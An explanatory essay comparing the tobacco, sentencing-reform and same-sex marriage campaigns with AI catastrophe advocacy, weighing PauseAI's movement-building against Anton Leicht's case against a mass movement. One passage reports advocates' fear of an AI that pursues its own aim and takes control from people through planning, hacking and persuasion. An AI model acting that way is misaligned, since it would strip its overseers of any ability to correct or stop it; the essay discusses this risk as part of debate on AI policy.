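# Do the lessons of tobacco, sentencing and marriage campaigns apply to advocacy on AI catastrophe?

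## Three campaigns that won, and what AI advocates want

AI catastrophe advocacy is the public effort to win policies that reduce the risk of advanced AI causing mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The cause is young and has few victories, so its supporters often look to older American campaigns to learn whom to recruit, what to ask for and how long the work might take. Popular models are tobacco control, sentencing reform and same-sex marriage, all of which started out weak and ended up changing national law.

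Others think the comparison is misleading. They argue that the older campaigns had a clear enemy, identifiable victims and a limited request, while AI advocates face shifting party lines, a harm that has not happened yet, and an industry whose own people both warn about the technology and resist regulation.

### Tobacco, 1964 to 2009

On 11 January 1964 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General (the federal government's chief spokesman on public health), released a report on smoking by a committee of experts. The committee had spent fourteen months reviewing more than 7,000 scientific articles, and excluded anyone who had already taken a stand on tobacco, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Terry chose a Saturday partly to limit the effect on the stock market and partly to get coverage in the Sunday papers. The committee concluded that smoking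 causes lung cancer in men and probably does in women. Congress responded with laws in 1965 and 1969 that together put health warnings on cigarette packets and took cigarette advertising off the air, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*.

The next big step came almost thirty years later, in November 1998, when 46 states settled lawsuits against the largest cigarette companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled on their own. The companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion over the first 25 years, restrict their marketing and open internal documents to the public, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*. Federal regulation took another decade. In June 2009 the Senate voted 79–17 and the House 307–97 for the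 Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. President Obama signed it on 22 June, giving the Food and Drug Administration authority over how companies make, distribute and market tobacco.

*Notes from the Field* (Arrazola, Husten and colleagues) reports that 42.4% of American adults smoked cigarettes in 1965. The rate fell to 9.9% in 2024, the first single-digit figure according to *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026), and to 9% in 2025, according to preliminary data. It is hard to say how much of the decline the campaign caused. The National Association of Attorneys General, in *The Master Settlement Agreement*, credits the 1998 deal with a "profound effect" and notes that cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019. But the association's members negotiated the deal and still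 enforce it, and much else changed in those years. *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (ABC News, 2026) lists taxes, price rises, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing social customs among the reasons for the long decline.

People have not stopped using nicotine either. Arrazola and colleagues found that between 2017 and 2023 the number of adults who only smoked cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million while the number who only vaped rose by about 7.2 million, so total tobacco use, which includes e-cigarettes under the federal definition, stayed flat. In May 2026, the head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids told the Associated Press that Trump administration cuts had eliminated the CDC's smoking office.

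### Sentencing, 2007 to 2018

The number of people in American state and federal prisons grew from about 200,000 in the early 1970s to about 1.6 million by 2009. Texas was an unlikely place for that trend to turn. In 2007 state analysts projected that Texas would need roughly 17,000 more prison beds within five years. Legislators put $241 million into drug treatment, halfway houses and other alternatives instead of building prisons to meet the projected increase. The increase did not happen, and in 2011 Texas closed a prison for the first time in its history.

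Congress moved more slowly. Under a 1986 law, five grams of crack cocaine carried the same five-year minimum sentence as 500 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio of 100 to 1. The Fair Sentencing Act, which President Obama signed in August 2010, cut the ratio to about 18 to 1 but did nothing for people already in prison under the old rule. The First Step Act, which President Trump signed on 21 December 2018, let them apply for shorter sentences. It also reduced some mandatory minimums and let many prisoners earn earlier release from prison through courses and work. The Senate passed it 87–12 and the House 358–36.

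Those are lopsided votes for a criminal justice bill, and a large part of why advocates elsewhere admire this campaign. But the change was modest, because federal prisons hold only about one in eight American prisoners, and long mandatory sentences remain in federal law and in many states.

### Same-sex marriage, 1983 to 2015

In 1983 a law student named Evan Wolfson wrote a thesis arguing that gay couples had a right to marry and that the gay rights movement should make marriage its goal. Much of the movement disagreed with him for the next ten years, as the gun-control campaigner Igor Volsky recounts in Common Dreams. Some thought marriage was a patriarchal institution not worth joining. Others feared a backlash that would set gay rights back by decades. In 1988 only about one in ten American adults agreed that gay couples should have the right to marry, according to ABC News' *How US adults'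 views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025).

Vermont created civil unions, a legal status short of marriage, in 2000, and Massachusetts became the first state to marry same-sex couples in 2004. But in November 2004 alone, voters in eleven states added bans on same-sex marriage to their constitutions. Californians did the same in 2008, a few months after their supreme court had allowed the marriages. Maine's voters repealed a law allowing same-sex marriage in 2009, and North Carolina's added a constitutional ban in May 2012. By then the campaign had lost statewide votes in more than thirty states. Its one real success at the ballot box was in Arizona, where voters rejected a ban in 2006 but passed a narrower one two years later.

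The run of ballot defeats ended on 6 November 2012, when Maine, Maryland and Washington voted to allow same-sex marriage and Minnesota refused to ban it. By then national opinion had already shifted, with Gallup first finding majority support in May 2011 (Gallup, 2020). On 26 June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that every state must marry same-sex couples and recognise their marriages from other states.

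Same-sex marriage has remained legal since then, but public support for it has slipped from its peak. Support rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Most of the recent decline is among Republicans, though support has fallen among independents too.

| Share saying same-sex marriage should be legal | 2022 | May 2026 |
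|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% | 87% |
| Independents | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans | 55% | 37% |

The gap between the parties is now 50 points, up from 47 a year earlier, which was already the widest in the series (Gallup, 2025). Republican support remains above its 2004 level of 22%, the earliest party figure in *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026). *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in their current or most recent sessions, lawmakers in at least eleven states have introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, most of which did not advance. More than 800,000 same-sex couples are married, and last year the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal asking it to overturn *Obergefell*.

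The three campaigns won different things. Marriage advocates got everything they asked for, about thirty years after Wolfson's thesis. Tobacco control advocates got a federal regulator 45 years after the Surgeon General's report, but tobacco companies still sell cigarettes. Sentencing reformers moved faster than the other two but got the least. Anyone who wants to copy these campaigns should probably first decide which kind of win they want, particularly if they think the danger from AI is only a few years off.

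### Unlikely allies

All three campaigns used unlikely allies, people who spoke for the cause although their party, job or past would lead an audience to expect the opposite. Luther Terry was a longtime smoker when he told the country that cigarettes cause cancer, as Harvard Health's *Surgeon General's 1964 report* (2014) notes. In Texas, Jerry Madden, a Republican who chaired the state House committee on prisons, led the push to spend on treatment instead of new cells. For marriage, the best-known example is Theodore Olson, the conservative lawyer who won the 2000 election case for George W. Bush and nine years later went to court to overturn California's ban on same-sex marriage.

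Terry fits the definition a little loosely. His smoking made him an unexpected critic of tobacco, but warning people about disease is a Surgeon General's job. Olson fits better, because nearly everything an audience knew about him suggested he would be on the other side. The tactic depends on that expectation, since listeners who don't know where a speaker is likely to stand have no reason to be surprised.

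### What AI catastrophe advocates fear, and who they are

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems are openly trying to make machines that outperform people at most intellectual work. People who campaign to prevent AI catastrophe believe that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a machine does what its makers intend. A system that pursued its own aim and was better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion might end up in charge, with no way for people to take back control. Many advocates also worry about deliberate misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a new pathogen. They disagree about how closely to tie their cause to present harms, meaning those that have already happened, such as lost jobs, copyright disputes and deaths linked to chatbots.

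As of late 2026, the people who hold these fears include staff at research institutes and at AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California has studied the problem since the 2000s and now argues for an international halt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest systems. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. A few of the loudest warnings come from people who build the systems or used to.

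For most of its history the cause relied on what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Sympathisers took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks and argued for caution from there. They won an executive order from President Biden in October 2023 that included transparency rules, and a British government institute that recruited researchers from leading AI companies to evaluate their models. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

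Other advocates prefer to appeal to the public. PauseAI, a protest group with branches in the United States and Britain, wants governments to stop the development of more powerful systems. It welcomes anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI, and forbids members to break the law. Its demonstrations are often very small. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, has attributed this to the temperament of people who understand the issue, who "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, among them Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. ControlAI, a non-profit that began in London, combines lobbying with public campaigns. Its staff brief legislators and ask them to support binding limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that far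 exceeds human ability, and its campaigns encourage voters to write to the same legislators.

These advocates call for measures ranging from mandatory safety tests to a worldwide halt. They agree much more on the danger than on the remedy.

### What it means for a lesson to transfer

AI advocates already borrow lessons from other movements. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. That may be good advice, but its success in climate campaigning doesn't show that it will work for AI.

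*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, examines the inference "it worked there, so it will work here". The book is about government programmes, but the same logic applies to campaigns. The inference relies on three assumptions: that the measure helped to cause the result there, that it can play the same part here, and that its support factors are present here. Support factors are the conditions a measure needs in order to work. They are easy to overlook when present, as oxygen is when someone lights a match.

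One of their cases is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where health workers taught mothers how to feed their children better, and child malnutrition fell. A similar project in Bangladesh achieved little. In many of the Bangladeshi households, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran the kitchen, so the mothers couldn't act on what they had learned. Wording the lesson from Tamil Nadu as "teach whoever controls the food" instead of "teach the mothers" might have made it work in both places.

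The tobacco lawsuits work the same way. Faunalytics' *Learning From The Anti-Smoking Movement To Help Animals* recounts that individual smokers sued cigarette companies for decades and got nowhere, because the companies replied that smoking was the smoker's own responsibility. In the 1990s the states sued over the same product and won more than $200 billion. Their support factor was a plaintiff the companies could not easily blame, since the states had paid the hospital bills for other people's smoking. Lawyers had also begun to coordinate their cases, and damaging company documents had come to light, so the choice of plaintiff may not fully explain the result. "Sue the industry" is therefore a poor summary of what tobacco control learned. An attorney general who sued today over a future AI catastrophe would have no comparable costs to recover.

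Finding support factors means looking for what differs between two cases, which people tend not to do once an analogy has persuaded them. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, proposed listing the likenesses and differences in two columns before acting on a comparison. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976, when a new strain killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A column of differences would have helped, because by 1976 doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu, and nobody had seen the new strain spread beyond the base.

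Campaigners who borrow from other campaigns usually list the similarities and leave out the differences. Faunalytics lists four parallels between smoking and farmed animals, among them a powerful industry and a practice that most people consider normal, but doesn't list any differences. One difference that looks serious is that a smoker who quits gains years of life, while most of the benefit of giving up meat goes to the animals. Volsky, in Common Dreams, argues that the gun control campaign can repeat the success of the marriage campaign because more and more families know somebody hurt by a gun, just as more and more families came to know a gay relative. But many of those families also know and like somebody who owns a gun, and marriage advocates had no problem quite like that.

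Two difficulties remain even when both columns are full. The first is that people chose these three campaigns because they succeeded. A movement that used the same tactics and lost is much less likely to become a model, so a tactic can look more effective than it is. The marriage campaign helps more than most with this problem because it lost so often. Anyone who credits a tactic with the wins of November 2012 can at least check whether advocates had also used it in the thirty-odd states where they lost.

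The other difficulty is that participants disagree about which tactics worked. Before the 2010 repeal of the ban on openly gay people serving in the American military, protesters loudly demanded the change while Washington insiders advised patience. Congress passed the repeal in the last days before party control of the House changed. The journalist Kerry Eleveld, who covered the fight, told Volsky that "everybody ended up being right to some extent". She may well be correct, but that lesson is hard to apply to other campaigns because it supports both pressing hard and waiting.

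For AI, the dispute is over the differences from the earlier campaigns, which mainly concern four things. An opposing camp is a group, such as an industry or a party, that the public recognises as opposing the cause. An identified victim is a named person known to have suffered the harm, rather than a number in a statistic or forecast. A bounded demand is one that advocates can state in a sentence and that an identifiable authority can grant in a way everyone can see. An insider is a current or former executive, researcher or other employee of a company in the industry under dispute. Sceptics of the comparison make a claim about each, and all four claims still need testing against the record.

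| | Claim about the older campaigns | Claim about AI catastrophe advocacy | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing camp | The public knew who was against the cause | Party lines shift, and no group clearly plays the opponent | Muddled sides in the older campaigns, or an AI opponent the public recognises |
| Victims | Identified victims had already suffered | The catastrophe has not happened, so it has no victims to name | Older wins that rested on statistics, or present harms that make people worry about catastrophe |
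| Demand | Advocates had a bounded demand | Demands run from safety tests to a worldwide halt | Older campaigns that fought over their demand, or an AI demand that is just as bounded |
| Insiders | Where there was an industry, it resisted, and insiders who spoke up broke with it | Insiders warn of disaster while their companies go on building and lobbying | Older industries that also split, or AI insiders whose warnings cost them something |

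## Whether the lessons transfer: three answers

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe disagree about how much they can learn from older campaigns. Some think the lessons apply directly, because persuading people and building coalitions works much the same way whatever the issue. Others think the lessons apply only once advocates have built what the older campaigns had, including a clear demand and a broad coalition. A third group thinks a popular movement about AI would do more harm than good.

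### Copying what worked

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued for copying older campaigns in 2023. She had come to AI from animal advocacy, and thought that people worried about AI were ignoring half of the methods available to them. They had an inside game but almost no outside game, meaning public pressure from people outside the institutions they want to change.

Elmore's historical examples include the abolition of slavery, votes for women, Prohibition, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which campaigned for the American drinking age of 21. These campaigns had very different victims, opponents and demands, and all of them won the laws they wanted. Elmore admits that it is hard to prove advocacy caused any of these laws. But she thinks it only has to make the difference occasionally to be worth trying, because the stakes are so high and so few people are doing it. That argument assumes that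 failed advocacy does little damage, which critics of a movement deny.

Elmore bases her account of how pressure works on animal advocacy. The Humane League protests against food companies to get them to treat animals better, while more radical groups break into factory farms to film the conditions. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, praised Tyson Foods for investing in a start-up that grows meat from cells while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. Companies tend to make concessions when they expect something worse if they refuse, and Elmore expects AI companies to do the same. In 2023, outside researchers who wanted to test a new model depended on the developer's goodwill. She thought they would have much more bargaining power if the developer needed their approval to calm the public.

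Elmore thinks the campaigner's job is to show what the public wants and why, while legislators and specialists settle the details of the policy. She prefers "pause" to "regulate" or "align" because people understand it without explanation and it is hard to twist into something harmful. A pause would also move the burden of proof onto companies, which would have to show that a system is safe before building it.

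Her biggest worry is partisanship. If Donald Trump took up the phrase "pause AI", she wrote, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. But she expects politicians to fight over AI even if advocates keep quiet.

Elmore argues mainly from examples. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, has a general theory of how movements grow, and applied it to AI in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025). It thinks that five ingredients decide whether a movement takes off:

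- a grievance that many people share
- a trigger event that puts the danger in plain view, as the Chernobyl disaster did for opponents of nuclear power
- leaders with a compelling story
- resources such as money, networks and media attention
- a political system that is open to change

Social Change Lab says that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements, so advocates have to organise before one happens. In June 2025 it thought that AI had not yet had such an event, that the cause had no leading voice, and that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it".

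Waging Nonviolence relies mainly on the climate movement as evidence that things can change quickly. Greta Thunberg began protesting alone outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, and soon millions of students were on strike. But many people have protested outside parliaments, and most of them did not start a movement. Another of its examples puts events in the wrong order. It says that activists used the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial recognition system had misidentified, to force cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, but police did not arrest Williams until January 2020.

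Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, is more cautious about applying the climate movement's model to AI. She told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics without splitting up because they share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. Some even benefit from allies they dislike. Insulate Britain blocked major roads, annoyed the public and by its own account failed, but it made home insulation a prominent issue, and Social Change Lab found that more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers wonders whether Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and people who fear extinction could ever agree on one goal.

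If movements grow only when certain ingredients are present, and AI advocacy lacks several of them, then the theory supports obtaining the missing ingredients before copying the older campaigns.

### Building the conditions first

The older campaigns also lacked these things when they began, as smokers' failed lawsuits and the early disputes over marriage show. AI advocacy today is therefore better compared with the early years of those campaigns than with their final years.

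PauseAI, an international organisation separate from Elmore's American group, takes roughly this view. Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, set it out in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026). They think good arguments have already reached many politicians but achieved little, because the politicians have no incentive to act on them. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked it to show more public support. To act, a politician in her place would have to use up influence and annoy an industry that her government may be courting, over an issue that few voters write to her about.

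Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for an international pause. Public support has to be visible enough that signing a treaty would be popular. Experts and other influential people have to agree that pausing is the responsible choice. Several major powers have to want a pause, and specialists need to have a workable treaty ready. Somebody also has to be able to turn a sudden shock into political action before the moment passes. PauseAI hopes to help with the public support, the pressure on governments and the readiness for a shock, and leaves most of the policy drafting to groups such as ControlAI. It has to start organising before the shock, because afterwards it would be too late to train anyone.

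PauseAI trains organisers who then train others. One reason is the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some experience of organising. PauseAI concludes that broadcasting to strangers will produce agreement but few activists, and that volunteers should recruit people they already know.

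The obvious worry is that somebody else will take over the movement. One critic of the plan compared it to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railroads but which arguably ended up protecting the railroads from competition. In the AI version, companies would accept a pause, win an exemption for their own "safety research", and use the rules to shut out everyone else.

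PauseAI has several replies. It wants a demand specific enough that a fake version would be obvious, with policy experts checking draft treaties for loopholes. National chapters run themselves but must accept a common charter, and the central organisation can stop them using the name. The group avoids taking sides between political parties. Its volunteers also look for problems in each other's proposals. When one suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, another with experience of climate campaigning quickly pointed out how companies might use them to look responsible. PauseAI also argues that people will be angry about AI anyway, and that without an organised movement they will form a disorganised one.

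These safeguards protect PauseAI better than they protect its cause. It can stop a wayward chapter from using its name, but it can't stop a senator from using voters' fear of AI to pass a bill about something else. Keeping its own supporters focused on extinction is also hard. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. In February 2026, about 300 people joined a London march that PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest up to then. One participant noticed that the group's own speaker never mentioned extinction. The same participant disputes PauseAI's claim that people worried about present harms came to support a pause at the meeting afterwards, and remembers only tables of people listing their concerns.

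The case for PauseAI is also an appeal for money, so readers should probably discount it a little. But the group had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries, so its small crowds don't prove that a better-funded movement would fail.

Other advocates would welcome the people PauseAI struggles to keep on the subject. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the cause has too few ordinary people and should go to them with the problems they already have. It cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the political group Humans First thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw the crowds. He calls these issues the "symptoms" and says the disease is a small group of unaccountable investors and executives.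 John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks advocates need to take "side roads" to the subject.

In Pittsburgh, activists have started a small coalition along these lines. Its members include two unions of about 1,000 people each, a student Democratic group and a university effective altruism club. Supporters of this approach also point to SB 1047, a fairly mild California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 after leading AI companies opposed it. They argue that if modest proposals provoke that much resistance, advocates gain little by being modest and need more people on their side.

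McCoy's diagnosis would certainly bring in more people, but it may not describe the same problem. Somebody who fears losing control of a superintelligent machine would fear it in a public laboratory too, even one with an elected board and no billionaires. A coalition against unaccountable executives could therefore achieve all its goals without removing that danger.

### Leicht's case against a movement

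Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks this kind of mismatch is almost unavoidable (*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, 2025). He shares the concern about safety and welcomes the public's existing support for regulation, but he objects to donors and organisers trying to turn that support into a movement.

Leicht argues that people join a movement because of a few broad ideas and some specific demands, and judge its success by whether they get what they demanded. Changing the demand can feel like betrayal and often leads to splits. But the policies that would make AI safer keep changing because the technology does. They depend, for instance, on how good Chinese models are and how much computing power companies use to train a system compared with running it. He thinks that a movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, or around a threshold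 of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, would already have had an unworkable demand by 2025. A small group of experts can drop an outdated proposal much more easily than a mass movement can.

He compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. AI safety advocates had no demand of that size when he wrote. Those in Washington were asking for measures such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which are useful but unlikely to draw large crowds to a protest.

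A movement can change its demands more easily if everyone can see whether the problem is getting better. Road safety campaigners could go from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could point to the number of deaths. Campaigners trying to prevent human extinction have no such count, because it hasn't happened. Some apparent victories might even make things worse. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, the public would probably feel safer, but outsiders would know less about what the models could do.

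Leicht expects that if the movement lacks a firm demand or a visible measure of progress, its supporters will drift towards related causes that are easier to explain, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of large technology companies. Politicians would follow them. A legislator who wants credit for regulating AI can choose from many popular measures that do nothing to prevent catastrophe, and a movement with vague demands would have trouble objecting.

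Leicht then argues that organising activists could weaken the popular support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. He credits genuine popular opposition, which reached the senators through figures such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. If AI safety donors had been organising the populist right beforehand, he says, supporters of the proposal could have dismissed every phone call as paid for by a lobby. Politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of what millions of other voters think, and activists who were recruited and placed are a much weaker sign.

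Finally, he expects the movement's worst moments to damage the experts. Research on protest suggests that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as separate. In AI safety, radicals and moderates often share donors and know one another, so an opponent could easily link them.

Leicht would prefer narrow groups, each representing people with a particular concern about AI. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made some progress by working on laws against sexual images of children. Artists could organise over copyright, and unions over jobs. Groups like these have stable demands that their members really hold, and they can support a wider safety bill when their interests overlap.

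### Replies to Leicht

McCoy told Transformer that this way of thinking is typical of the "anti-politics" of AI safety. In McCoy's view, Congress will pass laws about AI sooner or later, and the groups that have organised will shape them. Sherman replies more bluntly that the people who refuse to take side roads aren't getting anywhere on the main one.

Elmore's division of labour is a partial answer to the problem of changing policies. If the public supplies only the general aim, experts can revise the details without asking anyone to march for something new. PauseAI's demand for a treaty is also less tied to a particular technical threshold than Leicht's examples are. But PauseAI calls the pause an instrument and says it would back a better one if it appeared. That is sensible, though switching would require the sort of change that Leicht thinks popular movements handle badly.

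He may exaggerate how hard it is for populist movements to change their demands. He says that the energy behind leaving the European Union couldn't be moved to another issue, and points to the weak results of UKIP, the party that had campaigned to leave, in the years after the referendum. Since then, Nigel Farage, UKIP's best-known leader, has rebuilt much of the same coalition around migration and the complaint that elites betrayed the original vote. So populist movements can apparently change their demands, though perhaps not in a direction that policy experts would choose.

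Leicht's argument about sponsored support is harder to answer, but it proves less than he wants. Replying to critics, he said that he doesn't object to ordinary people taking up the issue on their own, and that if the public is as concerned as his critics say, nobody needs to build a movement. But public concern doesn't become an organised campaign on its own. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia recalls a politician's office claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys showed that about four in five people were worried about its effects. Bannon, too, already had an audience and an organisation before he used them to oppose the proposed ban.

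The narrow groups may be even more exposed to the charge. Leicht likes them partly because the public wouldn't identify them as AI safety organisations. If a reporter found out that donors who fear extinction were funding an artists' group that talked only about copyright, the group would look much more like a front than PauseAI, which puts its demand in its name.

Events in 2026 have given some support to his fear of guilt by association. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but the coverage still named it. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that burning down AI laboratories would be the proper reaction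 to the race. He said he regretted the wording. Transformer draws the opposite lesson from the violence, arguing that frightened people need an organisation that gives them something peaceful to do. It points out that decades of alarming climate messages haven't led to many attacks on oil executives. Both views could be right, since a movement might prevent some violence and still be blamed for the rest.

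Leicht concedes a drawback to his approach. He told Transformer that there is a "huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are on the inside and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it.

### Learning only from winners

A more basic objection to borrowing lessons from the model campaigns is that they all won. Suppose that 100 campaigns take place and ten win, and that nine of the ten winners and 81 of the 90 losers used unlikely allies. Anyone who studies only the winners will conclude that unlikely allies are close to essential. But nine of the 90 campaigns that used them won, and so did one of the ten that didn't, so the success rate was one in ten either way. The tactic made no difference, and studying the winners alone would not reveal that.

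Jamie Harris is a researcher at the Sentience Institute, which studies social movements for the benefit of animals and possible future sentient machines. In *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, Harris (2021) writes that a movement's success is only "weak evidence" for the tactics it used. Campaigns differ in dozens of ways that might matter, and a handful of cases can't show which differences affected the outcome. The evidence is stronger if the same pattern appears in many movements, and if those movements resemble the one that wants advice.

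Harris lists features that affect how closely movements resemble each other, such as how powerful a movement is, whether it wants something new or defends the status quo, and whether it is led by the people it would benefit. Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, seems to have overlooked this last feature. Its models included the suffragettes, the American civil rights movement and Indian independence. In all three, people were fighting for their own rights, while environmentalists mostly speak for others. Roger Hallam, one of the group's founders, claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last between three and six months. After about three years of protest on and off, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals.

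For similar reasons, Harris leaves the gay rights movement off the institute's list of priority cases. That judgement applies less clearly to AI, because people who fear an AI catastrophe, unlike animals, can campaign for themselves. In principle, everyone alive would benefit from preventing one. But few people feel that interest as strongly as a couple who want to marry, so AI advocacy may still resemble a movement on behalf of others.

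Academic research is less help than campaigners might hope. Harris (2019), in *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature*, found that historians mostly want to explain the past and sociologists to develop theories, so neither group spends much time testing which tactics worked. Guides written for activists do make claims about what works, but without enough evidence. PauseAI takes its idea of how organisations should divide the work from *Doing Democracy* (2001), in which the activist Bill Moyer describes five movements but, as Harris notes, simply asserts what caused their results. McAdam's study of Freedom Summer is much better evidence, because he could compare the people who went with the people who dropped out. But it explains who turns up to a campaign, and is little help in predicting whether the campaign will win.

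Leicht has the same difficulty. The Leave campaign and the seat belt campaign both succeeded, and he doesn't name a movement that failed in the way he predicts.

In *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, Harris (2021) rated several movements on their success and tactics and looked for patterns. Some of these movements had mixed or poor records, such as the American campaigns against abortion and for prisoners' rights. The sample is small and the ratings are Harris's own, but Harris suggests that change is more likely when credible professionals press for it before the general public joins in. In Britain's campaign against slavery, for example, members of Parliament led the early work. There is also weak evidence that laws become harder to pass when an issue attracts a lot of public attention, especially if the laws are unpopular.

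Both findings support Leicht more than Elmore. But Harris recommends starting with professional work and adopting broader tactics when good opportunities arise. AI catastrophe advocates pursued an inside strategy for years before most of them considered appealing to the public, so they may have already taken that first step. A better test would need to include campaigns that failed, as well as disputes more like this one, such as those over nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

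### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts about AI politics that evidence could settle, at least in part.

One question is whether the public can recognise an opponent without the issue becoming tied to one political party. Elmore expects a partisan fight whatever advocates do, while PauseAI is betting that it can stay out of one. McCoy has already chosen billionaires as his opponent, and they are probably easier to campaign against on the left than on the right.

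The answers also depend on what happens to people who join because of a present harm. McCoy and Sherman think somebody who comes to a meeting about a lost job or a data centre can learn to worry about catastrophe. Leicht thinks this person will change the movement instead. Researchers have begun testing in experiments which messages move people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) recommends one of these experiments to advocates, a trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults.

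Leicht's argument also depends on how long a demand stays useful. It is strongest if every useful policy goes out of date within a year or two, and much weaker if a single demand, such as a treaty, can stay worth winning for as long as the campaign takes. AI advocates have been making public demands since 2023, so there is now a record to check.

Many of the warnings come from inside the industry, which could help or hurt the cause. Leicht considers the cause's two main assets to be the credibility of experts and the public's existing support. Elmore thinks that people who take jobs at AI companies confuse the public, because it isn't obvious why anyone would help build something they believe could kill everyone. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, has made a similar point about the companies. If people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three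 biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong".

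## Whether AI risk has an opposing camp

It is unclear whether AI advocates should want an opposing camp. Having one would make it possible to win an ally as surprising as Theodore Olson, the conservative lawyer who argued for same-sex marriage, but half the country might then refuse to listen.

### Why an unlikely ally persuades

A statement works as evidence in much the same way as a medical test. A test that comes back positive for everybody tells a doctor nothing, even though it never misses a sick patient. To be useful it has to come back positive more often for sick people than for healthy ones. A listener can likewise ask how much likelier a speaker would be to make a claim if it were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, expresses this in odds:

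*odds after = odds before × (chance the speaker says it if true ÷ chance the speaker says it if false)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a listener gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 3. A known supporter of the cause would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false, because supporters tend to believe such things anyway. Hearing it from a supporter therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the listener's belief to about 27%. A known opponent would make the claim with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. Hearing it from an opponent therefore multiplies the odds by 6, to 2 to 1, which raises the listener's belief to about 67%.

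| Speaker | Says it if true | Says it if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known supporter | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 27% |
| Known opponent | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 67% |
| Equally likely to be either | 0.6 | 0.425 | 1.41 | 32% |

The bottom row is the important one for AI. It covers a listener who can't tell which camp the speaker belongs to, so its probabilities are the averages of the other two rows, and belief reaches only about 32%. With these numbers, a listener who hears the claim should be about 88% confident that the speaker was a supporter all along, even if the speaker is in fact an opponent who has had a painful change of heart.

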